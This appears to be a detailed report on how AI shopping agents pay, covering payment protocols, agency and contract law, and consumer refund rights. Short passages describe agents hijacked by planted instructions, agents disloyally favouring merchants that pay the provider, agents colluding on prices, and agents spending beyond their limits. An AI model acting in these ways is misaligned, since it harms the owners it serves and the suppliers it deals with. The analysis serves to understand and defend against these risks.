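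Mastercard's Agent Pay lets merchants accept purchases by agents under their existing card agreements. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it in March 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, it joins the owner's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The owner first confirms her intent with a biometric check. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a system that other payment networks can use. The record would help the traveller only if her recorded instructions included "refundable".

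Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that AP2 and Verifiable Intent are complementary because AP2 standardises how people define and communicate what an agent may do, while Verifiable Intent standardises how companies store and check that permission as evidence. The FIDO Alliance announced that Google and Mastercard have contributed the two systems to a FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

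The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects an AI chat to a merchant's checkout. OpenAI used the protocol for Instant Checkout, the feature it later shelved. Stripe's Shared Payment Token works for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A token limited to this airline and $560 would prevent a thief from shopping elsewhere and the airline from charging more. The token does not record the fare conditions the traveller asked for.

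The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify and several large retailers, covers more of the purchase, from the cart to updates on the order. Signed mandates are optional and, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, apply only if both the business and the shopping platform support them. The April 2026 version of that page did not let either side switch back to an unprotected checkout after they had agreed to use mandates. A business and a platform that never agree to use them can still complete a sale, but without the evidence that mandates provide.

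The newest proposal deals with permissions that last for weeks or months. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the standards for card payments, released a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared system where payment companies could register an owner's permission, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own EMVCo (Subscription Insider, *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, 2026).

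PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need with an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. After three $70 purchases, totaling $210, a fourth for $100 would exceed the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 also has a budget limit, but someone has to keep the running total. With Intent Services, different banks and merchants could consult the same total. The comment period ended on 30 September, and adoption is voluntary.

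| Protocol | Who runs it | What it can prove | Merchant of record | Does it assign losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance, after Google's donation | The purchase met the signed limits | Normally the seller, as the payee in the mandate | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | An approved agent sent this request | The seller | No; Visa's network rules decide when the cardholder is responsible |
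| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google for Verifiable Intent | The owner's identity and instructions, and the purchase that followed | The seller, under its existing card agreement | No |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | The token was valid for this seller and amount | The seller | No |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify and retailers | The contents of the order; with AP2 added, the owner's approval | The seller | No |
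| EMVCo draft | Six card networks | Whether a lasting permission still applied and how much of it remained | Left to other rules | No |

A single purchase can use several of these protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no one protocol will win. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Meta, Walmart and others are developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). For now, how much evidence the traveller has depends partly on which protocols her agent and the airline both support.

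### Do signed mandates settle disputes?

AP2's documentation proposes that a card network could settle a dispute by comparing the owner's complaint with the checkout mandate she signed. This should work for some disputes. If the airline charged $640 after signing a checkout for $560, the documents would show the discrepancy. They would also show that an owner had approved a particular ticket if she later denied it.

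Merchants worry about such denials. Reshmi Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, expects some buyers to claim falsely that their agent "went rogue". She says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that a dispute without a signed mandate is a coin flip, and that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Worldpay works for merchants and sells tools for detecting agents, so it has an interest in stressing this risk. Still, a merchant with no record of the owner's approval would struggle to rebut a false claim.

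A mandate cannot show that the agent understood its owner or acted loyally. Suppose the agent provider earns a fee from one airline, and the agent picks that airline's refundable fare at $590 over an equally good one at $540. Both fares meet the $600 limit. The signatures would be valid for either, and the mandate would not reveal the fee or the cheaper fare.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hijacking an AI model with planted instructions, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandate's limits are meant to cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. The traveller's loss was below her $600 cap.

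The documentation also presents the owner's signed checkout as protection against an agent that invents details or buys the wrong thing. This works well when she signs the final purchase, because what she signs includes the airline's own description of the fare. When she approves just the instruction, the agent signs the final purchase, and her signature covers only the limits.

The airline also has a conflict of interest in checking those limits, because it profits from the sale. The credential provider and the network check the payment, but the airline checks whether the ticket is one she permitted. A careless or dishonest merchant could approve a purchase outside her limits. Anyone who later obtains the full checkout mandate can repeat the check, so there would be evidence of the merchant's failure.

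Even a perfect record would not determine who pays. "No liability shift exists yet," Suresh writes, meaning that no network rule shifts these losses based on the security each party used. She and Wagman both find no settled answer on who pays for purchases the owner did not intend. American Express has promised to back cardholders' purchases by registered agents, but that promise does not settle how much the merchant would have to absorb.

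### Richer mandates and decision logs

Supporters of mandates can reply that these are gaps in the current records, which better records would narrow. A "refundable" field would have stopped the $560 purchase. If companies also kept the owner's original words, a reviewer could check whether the agent had turned them into the right fields.

A decision log could cover the agent's choice by listing the search results, the offers the agent received, its messages to the airline's agent and its model version. If the results included a refundable seat at $595 and the agent passed over it, the log would suggest that the agent made an error. If the airline's agent had called the $560 fare refundable, the log would suggest that the airline was at fault. Testing the agent's loyalty would also require a record of what merchants were paying the provider.

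The agent provider would write these logs and could leave events out. A digital signature would not reveal the omission, because it can show only that nobody altered the log after it was signed. An AI model's explanation of its choice may also differ from what caused the choice, so a reviewer should give more weight to the log's record of what the agent saw and did.

Suresh proposes reputation scores that track each agent's returns and chargebacks across merchants. A high return rate could reveal an agent that often buys the wrong thing, even when each purchase looks valid, but it would not prove what went wrong with the traveller's ticket.

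Fuller records reduce the owner's privacy. The traveller may have told her agent that she wants a refundable ticket because she is waiting for medical results. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both limit this exposure through selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal only the parts of a record that a company needs. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent, co-developed with Google* explains that selective disclosure also applies to disputes. But a dispute about what the agent understood may depend on the conversation she wanted to keep private.

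Her spending limit is sensitive too. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining tests, agents that overpaid had often told the seller their budget. AP2 should reduce this risk because it sends the limit to the payment companies and not to the merchant. However, a merchant may act as its own payment processor, and would then receive the limit with the payment. The price of this ticket would already be set, but the merchant could keep the figure and use it the next time she shops.

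More detailed mandates also take effort. Merchants have to describe refunds, baggage and warranties in fields that other companies' software can check, and owners have to read longer approval screens. An owner who checks twenty conditions before each trip has done much of the shopping herself. She could instead approve the final ticket, which takes less reading and puts her signature on the actual fare. Many people may prefer that. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

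## When an owner is bound by what the agent agreed

The airline can hold the traveller to its fare conditions only if she has a contract with it. She never saw the fare, and her AI agent accepted it against her instructions. When a human go-between does this, lawyers use the law of agency to decide whether the customer is bound. Whether her bank must refund the payment is a separate question, because payment law has its own test of what a customer authorised.

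The standard US summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 2006. Courts rely on it, although it is not a statute. A federal appeals court applied it as the federal common law of agency in a case about unsolicited text messages, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*.

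### How the rules work for a human agent

Suppose the traveller had sent a human assistant to buy the ticket. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that exists when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. If the assistant has authority and says whom he is acting for, the contract is between the traveller and the airline, and the assistant is not a party to it.

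An agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to take the action. This covers more than her exact words, because no instruction settles every detail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays a courier $150, although two others charge $100 and $75. He probably has implied authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) contains an earlier version of the example, in which the assistant has a $100 limit. If he spent $150, he would owe the extra $50 himself.

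The traveller told her assistant to buy a refundable ticket, so he had no actual authority to buy a non-refundable one. If she had not mentioned refunds, he probably would have had that authority.

The airline may still be able to hold the traveller to the deal through apparent authority. To do so, it must reasonably believe that the assistant has authority, and that belief must come from something the traveller did, not from the assistant's own assurances.

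*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, a Duke University law professor who was the Restatement's lead drafter, discusses one case in which a company was not bound and one in which it was. In the first, a man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because a company email address shows some connection with the company but not authority to buy railcars for it. In the second, from 1917, Thomas Edison's recording company had told its agent to offer singers payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent promised to pay them regardless of revenue, as was normal in the music business. The singers did not know about the limit, and the court held the company to its agent's promise.

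"Refundable" could be a private limit of the same kind. If the traveller had let her assistant book with this airline for years and had always paid, the airline could reasonably assume that he was free to choose the fare, unless she had told the airline that she bought only refundable tickets.

A principal can also accept an unauthorised deal afterwards. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that this binds her as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. Her conduct can count as acceptance. If the traveller reads the airline's confirmation, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and keeps it for weeks, the airline can argue that she ratified the purchase. She generally has to know the important facts first, so a confirmation that left out the refund terms would be weak evidence of ratification. According to Ham, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, a party that obtained the ratification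 by misrepresentation cannot rely on it.

If the traveller is not bound, the airline can claim compensation from the assistant. Anyone who makes a contract in another person's name implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. Lawyers call this promise the warranty of authority, and an agent who breaks it has to compensate the outsider. If the airline refunds the traveller's $560 and resells the seat for $400, it can claim the $160 difference from the assistant. Riedl and Desai note that the warranty saves outsiders from having to check every agent's authority. The claim fails if the airline knew that the assistant lacked authority, or if he had given notice that he was not promising he had it.

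If apparent authority does bind the traveller, she has her own claim against the assistant, because an agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within his actual authority. So an assistant who breaks an instruction usually ends up paying, whether he has harmed the traveller or the seller, provided he has the money, and this gives him a good reason to read the fare rules.

### What is missing when the agent is software

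Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program "cannot be an agent". DeMott explains that an agent has to be a legal person, meaning one that can hold rights and owe obligations. A company qualifies, and so does a child able to do the job, but a program does not. A program also has no money, as the law firm Gamma Law points out in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Courts cannot order software to pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer, an operator or some other legal person.

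The airline therefore cannot claim for breach of the warranty of authority, and the traveller cannot claim for disobedience. After a court decided whether the traveller was bound, the losing side could try to recover its loss from the human assistant. With software, that side may have to bear the loss itself.

Outsiders lose another protection when they do not know who is behind an AI agent. A human agent who conceals that he is acting for someone becomes a party to the contract and has to perform it himself. Riedl and Desai apply this to bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. If nobody turns up, a restaurant with no card on file cannot bill anyone unless it can trace the person or company behind the bot. Riedl and Desai suggest that developers train AI agents to disclose whom they represent.

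Desai and Riedl, a business law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, point out that agency law disciplines human agents through lost pay, damages and sometimes criminal penalties, none of which deters a program. The penalty therefore has to fall on someone who can change the program.

### Three ways to fill the gap

The simplest approach treats the agent as the owner's tool. DeMott compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, calculator or fax machine, and concludes that its malfunctions have the same consequences for the user as theirs do, even when neither user nor designer anticipated them. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the main US model for state laws on electronic contracts, also call such software a tool. Under this approach, the traveller is bound much as if she had clicked on the wrong fare herself.

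Merchants can easily rely on this rule, and it stops owners from keeping the good deals and disowning the bad ones. But unlike a typewriter, an agent chooses which fare to buy, and its provider can change how it behaves overnight by switching to another model without the traveller noticing. It is also unclear whose tool the agent is, because the traveller gives it tasks but the provider runs it on its own computers and writes its standing instructions. The Act's drafters anticipated part of this problem in 1999. They assumed that programs would act only within preset limits, but noted that courts could reinterpret the definition if programs learned to act autonomously.

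A court could instead apply the agency rules by analogy and ask whether a human with the same instructions would have had authority. The test for actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, which is hard to apply to software. The court could avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the traveller's words.

Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with alignment training, which developers use partly to make models respect users' unstated wishes. They mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. An instruction to buy groceries normally implies getting a good price, but during a bird flu outbreak a human shopper might also struggle to decide whether to pay more or come home without eggs.

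Signed mandates would make the analogy easier to apply, because AP2's checkout mandate shows the merchant directly what the owner allows. If the mandate contains a "refundable" limit, the airline cannot reasonably believe that the agent may buy a non-refundable fare. If the mandate names only the airline, it supports the airline's case. An airline that sold a $640 ticket could still say it had no reason to doubt the agent's authority, because it normally does not see the owner's price limit.

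Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms to prevent, and rely heavily on existing online shopping systems to prevent them. A merchant's systems control which requests from other companies' software to accept, card companies check that the buyer can pay, and a chargeback can reverse some errors. These checks should stop an agent from buying something its owner cannot afford, but they would not have stopped the $560 fare.

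The remaining approach treats the agent provider as the legal agent and the software as the provider's tool. The provider is a company, so it can agree to act for the traveller and can pay damages if it disobeys her. Whether it is her legal agent depends on whether it agreed to act for her and under her control. Neither calling the product an "agent" nor denying an agency relationship in the terms of service settles that question.

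A provider could argue that its customers buy a service and do not control it. DeMott describes a case in which a commercial sponsor gave a website operator $8,000. The court found no agency relationship, because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published. The traveller has a stronger argument for an agency relationship, because the provider offers to carry out her instructions on each purchase and she can tell it to stop.

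A case about hiring gives this approach some support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 ruling in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The ruling is weak authority on shopping because it concerned discrimination law and only let the claim go forward.

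If the provider rents its model from a developer, the traveller could argue that the developer is a subagent, meaning someone the agent appoints to do part of the job. But a developer that only supplies a model has probably not agreed to buy anything for her. Even if it had, the provider would be responsible to her for the developer's conduct.

The table applies each approach to the flight. It ignores bank refunds and anything in the provider's terms that limits its liability.

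| What happened | Human assistant | Software as the owner's tool | Agency rules by analogy | Provider as legal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline could see that she allowed only refundable fares | Airline | Traveller, unless the law of mistake releases her | Airline | Airline |
| She told only her agent, and her own conduct gave the airline reason to trust it | Assistant | Traveller | Traveller | Provider |
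| She asked only for prices, and the airline had nothing but the agent's word that it could buy | Assistant | Traveller | Airline | Provider |
| She never mentioned refunds | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |

When the airline could see the limit, it bears the loss even if the provider is the legal agent. It cannot complain about a lack of authority it knew about, assuming the airline is treated as knowing any limit its software has read. When the traveller never mentioned refunds, she probably bears the loss under every approach, unless a careful agent would have asked her about them.

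Current US law is closest to the tool approach, which leaves most of these losses with the traveller. She can give clearer instructions or choose another provider, but she cannot fix the agent.

### Statutes that let programs make contracts

Section 14 of the Uniform Act prevents the traveller from arguing that there is no contract because no person agreed to this fare. In the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

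Section 14 allows a contract to exist, but the airline also has to connect it to the traveller. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The airline can prove this with any kind of evidence, including a security procedure. A passkey login or a signed mandate would be strong evidence that the agent was the traveller's and not a thief's.

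Congress passed a matching rule in 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter (E-SIGN), a court may not reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it. The agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but E-SIGN contains no test for deciding when it is. The court has to look for a test in other law, so it must again choose between treating the agent as a tool and applying agency rules. States that adopt the Uniform Act may use it in place of the federal rule.

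The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. For the $560 ticket, that person is most naturally the traveller. If she had asked her agent only to compare prices, she could argue that she was not using it to buy anything.

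The Model Law also prevents a party from relying on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew or should have known this. Suppose the airline's agent offers the $560 seat for $56. The traveller cannot insist on that price if the airline could not reasonably have expected the offer and she should have realised that. The same rule could release her from the non-refundable ticket if the airline had seen her "refundable" limit. It would not help her if she had mentioned refunds only to her own agent, because the airline could not have known that the purchase would surprise her.

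### Can the owner undo the mistake?

Section 10 of the Uniform Act gives people a right to cancel some mistaken orders. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, on these conditions:

- The electronic agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, she promptly tells the other side about it and says that she did not intend to be bound.
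- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other side asks her to.
- She has not used it or benefited from it.

A contract cannot take away this right to cancel. The right typically protects someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated order form and has no chance to correct it. A seller can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

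The right does not seem to cover a deal between two programs. It applies to an error "made by the individual", and the official comments treat an error by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls outside it. The traveller could say that she made a mistake herself by approving a mandate without the word "refundable", but she was dealing with her own agent at the time, not the airline's. If a court decided that her agent really belonged to the provider, she might be able to undo her instruction to the provider, but the provider did not sell her the ticket.

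Section 10 would not protect her either if she approved each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, because approval gives her a chance to correct the error. The section protects shoppers who order directly from a seller's machine, but it offers little to those who buy through their own agents.

Another part of section 10 looks more promising. If two parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, the one that followed it can escape an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. The rule covers errors by machines as well as people. Checking a purchase against a signed mandate could be such a procedure. If the traveller's mandate said "refundable" and the airline skipped the agreed check, she would have an argument for cancelling.

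The airline could object that section 10 covers errors in transmissions between the parties, and that her agent transmitted its order correctly but chose the wrong fare. She could answer that the comments count a mistyped order as an error, even though the buyer's computer transmits exactly what he typed. The airline's terms might also exclude this right, since the ban on contracting out covers the individual's right to cancel but not the rule on security procedures.

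The parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern everything else. Under the law of mistake, the outcome usually depends on what the other side knew. When programs act for both sides, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts, as Singapore's courts did in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades.

### When the seller's agent makes the mistake

Sellers have also tried to avoid responsibility for their software. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The same answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought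 his tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

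The case gets more attention than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind any court. Air Canada supplied little evidence and did not produce the full terms of its contract with Moffatt. Blycha and colleagues cite the case on a company's responsibility for what its automated agents do. It is a useful example of that responsibility but weak support for a general rule.

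By similar reasoning, the traveller would have a good claim if the airline's agent had described the $560 fare as refundable. She could claim the full $560, because without the false description she would have bought the refundable seat and got her money back.

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself, and the tribunal did not expect him to look for contradictions elsewhere on the site. But an AI agent can read the linked policy in seconds, so an airline could argue that it was unreasonable for the agent to rely on the chatbot alone. The traveller could reply that the airline wrote both statements and was better placed to make them consistent.

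The tool approach binds both sellers and buyers, but sellers can usually prevent errors more easily because they can test their own agents and read the logs. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI customer service quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. A traveller who rents her agent from a provider cannot do much testing.

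### What an owner may owe to outsiders

An agent can also harm people who have no contract with its owner. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those they commit on a "frolic" of their own. DeMott argues that the owner of a malfunctioning program cannot use that exception, because a program has no pursuits of its own. Still, the injured person often has to show that the owner was careless, for example by giving an agent more access than it needed, because people are not automatically liable for all the damage their tools do.

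An agent's unpredictability may be a poor defence against such a claim. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put companies on notice. A company can be liable without having foreseen the exact mistake if it could have foreseen that kind of harm. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether companies that deploy agents should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

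Breaking competition law could cost an owner much more. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

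Suppose ten companies' agents agree to pay at most $90 for a part that would otherwise cost $100, and each company buys 10,000 of them. Each company saves $100,000, and the suppliers lose $1 million. US antitrust law lets victims claim three times their loss and collect the whole amount from any one conspirator. A company that saved $100,000 could therefore face a claim for $3 million.

Liability would depend on how the agents arrived at the $90. *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance* (Donoho, 2025) quotes the basic rule that express collusion is illegal and tacit collusion is not. If the agents exchange messages promising not to go above $90, that looks like an express agreement. If each agent watches the market and independently refuses to pay more, that is probably lawful. Many cases will fall in between, and Linklaters' *Agentic AI* says the line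 between lawful conduct and illegal price signalling has traditionally been difficult to draw.

The companies could argue that no human at any of them agreed to anything, but Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* notes that there is little precedent on agreements that AI facilitates. The closest case is the US government's against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that landlords who fed confidential data into the shared system had made an unlawful agreement to align prices, although they rejected most of its recommendations. If courts accept that theory, companies could be liable for sharing information through a common agent provider even if they never contacted each other.

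A spending cap would not stop buyers' agents from colluding, because they collude to spend less. A company would have to restrict what its agent may discuss with other buyers' agents, and keep the messages so that someone can check them.

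## Refund rights by payment method

The traveller next asks her bank for the $560. Whether she gets it back depends more on how her agent paid than on what it did wrong. Credit cards, debit cards, wires and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) come under different laws, each with its own test for which payments a customer can get back.

The table compares three versions of the purchase under each payment method. It covers only refunds that the law requires from a bank or card company. Card networks and merchants often refund more, and a traveller whom the airline misled can also claim against the airline.

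| How the agent paid | The agent ignored "refundable" | The airline sold the fare as refundable, then refused a refund | A thief stole her details and bought a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Probably no refund | Probably a refund, if she meets the deadlines and limits | Full refund, or all but $50 |
| US debit card or consumer bank transfer | Probably no refund | No refund | All but $50 if she reports it quickly |
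| US wire or business bank transfer | No refund if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | No refund | Usually no refund if the bank followed the procedure |
| Stablecoin, through x402 | No refund | No refund | No refund |
| EU card or bank transfer | Probably no refund | Depends on national law | All but €50, unless she was grossly careless |
| UK credit card | Probably no refund | Refund, if the ticket cost more than £100 | Full refund, or all but £35 |

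### US credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its detailed rules, Regulation Z, protect Americans who pay by credit card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes the regulation with official comments on how to apply it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use of the card is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The cardholder then owes at most the lesser of $50 and the amount the thief spent before she reported the unauthorised use.

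A cardholder usually loses nothing to online theft. When a thief orders with only the card number, the issuer cannot charge her even the $50, because it has provided no way to identify the person using the card. The issuer must also investigate before it makes her pay, and the Act (reproduced by OpenJurist) puts the burden of proof on the issuer.

The traveller's agent is a harder case, because she did give it permission to buy a flight. Regulation Z leaves the question of authority to state law, so all the arguments about tools and legal agents come up again. In a close human parallel covered by the CFPB comments, a cardholder lends her card to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what she allowed. She owes the full amount unless she had already told the issuer that this person could no longer use the card. An issuer would compare the AI agent to that colleague, and could add that the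 traveller benefited from holding a valid ticket for several weeks. As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

She can also dispute the charge as a billing error. *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts as billing errors charges for goods or services "not accepted by the consumer or the consumer's designee", or not delivered as agreed. According to the CFPB comments, this covers the wrong goods, the wrong quantity and late delivery, but not complaints about the quality of something she accepted. She does not have to contact the merchant first.

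This right is useful against a seller who breaks a promise. If the airline's signed checkout listed the ticket as "refundable", she can argue that the airline did not deliver what it agreed to sell. The right is much less useful against her own agent's mistake, because the agent ordered a non-refundable ticket and the airline supplied one. The issuer could also call the agent her "designee" and say that the agent accepted the ticket for her. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin expects some owners to try anyway, by describing a purchase they regret as one they never accepted. If that works, the merchant normally pays, because the issuer recovers the refund through the card network.

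She must also send a billing-error notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks. People often book flights months ahead. If she buys a ticket in March for an August trip and cancels in July, the deadline will have passed before she learns that she needed a refundable one.

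Regulation Z's other protection lets a cardholder raise a claim she has against the seller with the card issuer, and withhold payment while the dispute continues. The CFPB text sets several conditions:

- She has made a good-faith attempt to settle the matter with the seller.
- The purchase cost more than $50.
- It took place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law decides where an online purchase took place.
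- She still owes money on it. Her claim cannot exceed the unpaid part of that purchase when she first complains, so a traveller who has paid off her whole card bill has nothing left to withhold.

The $50 and distance conditions fall away in a few cases, for example when the seller and the issuer are the same company.

A cardholder can raise against the card issuer only the claims she already has against the airline. If contract law binds her to a non-refundable fare, she has no claim to raise. She also can't raise tort claims, which are claims for wrongs other than breach of contract. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, so an American in his position would have to argue to the issuer that the airline broke its contract.

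### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. What the customer owes after a theft depends on how fast she reports it, as set out in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

| When she tells the bank | The most she owes |
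|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or login is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised payment | No cap on unauthorised payments made after the 60 days and before her report |

Suppose an owner notices on Monday that her debit card is missing. A thief spends $300 by Wednesday and another $900 before she calls the bank the following week. If she had called by Wednesday, she would have owed at most $50. Because she waited, she owes $50 plus the later $900, capped at $500. The bank has to show that a prompt call would have prevented the later spending, and the 60-day rule requires similar proof. Owners who delegate a lot could miss the 60-day deadline, since someone whose agent makes dozens of small purchases a month can easily overlook a strange one.

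These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The CFPB's definition looks generous at first, because its test is "actual authority" and it does not mention apparent authority. The traveller's agent had no actual authority to buy a non-refundable fare.

But the definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" an access device (a card, a code or some other way into the account). The exclusion lasts until she tells the bank that this person's payments are no longer authorised. The official comment uses the same example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and says the consumer is "fully liable". If she gives an agent her bank login and a $600 limit, and it spends $6,000, the bank can refuse to refund any of it.

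The consumer cannot get a refund by arguing that a program is not a "person" and so falls outside the exclusion. Regulation E does define a person as a human being or an organisation, but it also requires an unauthorised transfer to come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is only her tool, she made the payment herself, so it was not unauthorised. If the agent provider made the payment, the exclusion applies because the provider is an organisation and she gave it access.

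An owner whose agent pays with a token has a somewhat better argument that she furnished nothing, because the agent never sees the card number. The bank would probably answer that a token also gives access to the account. This dispute hardly matters with ChatGPT Wallet, because the owner confirms each purchase with her face or fingerprint and so makes the payment herself.

Refund rights are least certain when a criminal hijacks an agent. A payment is unauthorised if the person making it got the access device by fraud or robbery. But a criminal who plants instructions in a web page can get the owner's agent to use her login without ever obtaining it himself. The owner would say that the criminal made the payment, and the bank would say that her agent did.

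Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks "largely settled." On this view, someone who hands over credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The text of Regulation E supports this view for ordinary agent errors. The view is less convincing for hijacked agents and tokens, which the comments do not mention.

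An owner who stops trusting her agent should therefore tell her bank. Switching the agent off in the provider's app may not be enough, because the exclusion ends only when she notifies the bank. If the agent still has access and buys something the next day, she might have to pay for it.

Debit card users also lack the right to dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. *Disputed Territory* (2020), from the credit union trade association NAFCU, notes that Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, is unique in allowing such disputes. If the airline mislabelled the fare, a traveller who paid by debit card has to rely on the card network's own rules or a claim against the airline.

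### Wires and business payments

Companies get less protection than consumers. Their bank transfers, like all wire transfers, fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a security procedure, such as codes, encryption keys or a call-back. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment order even if nobody at the company authorised it.

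Suppose a small manufacturer lets its purchasing agent send payment orders through the bank's business portal, and the agent pays $56,000 on an invoice for $5,600. The order arrives with the right credentials and passes every check. The bank owes the manufacturer no refund, although the manufacturer can ask the supplier for the extra $50,400. The bank would generally owe no refund even if a criminal had taken over the agent and paid himself.

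Article 4A has an exception for a customer who can prove that the culprit was not someone the customer trusted with payments and did not get in through the customer's systems or information. This exception seldom helps an agent's owner, because owners usually share their own credentials with their agents.

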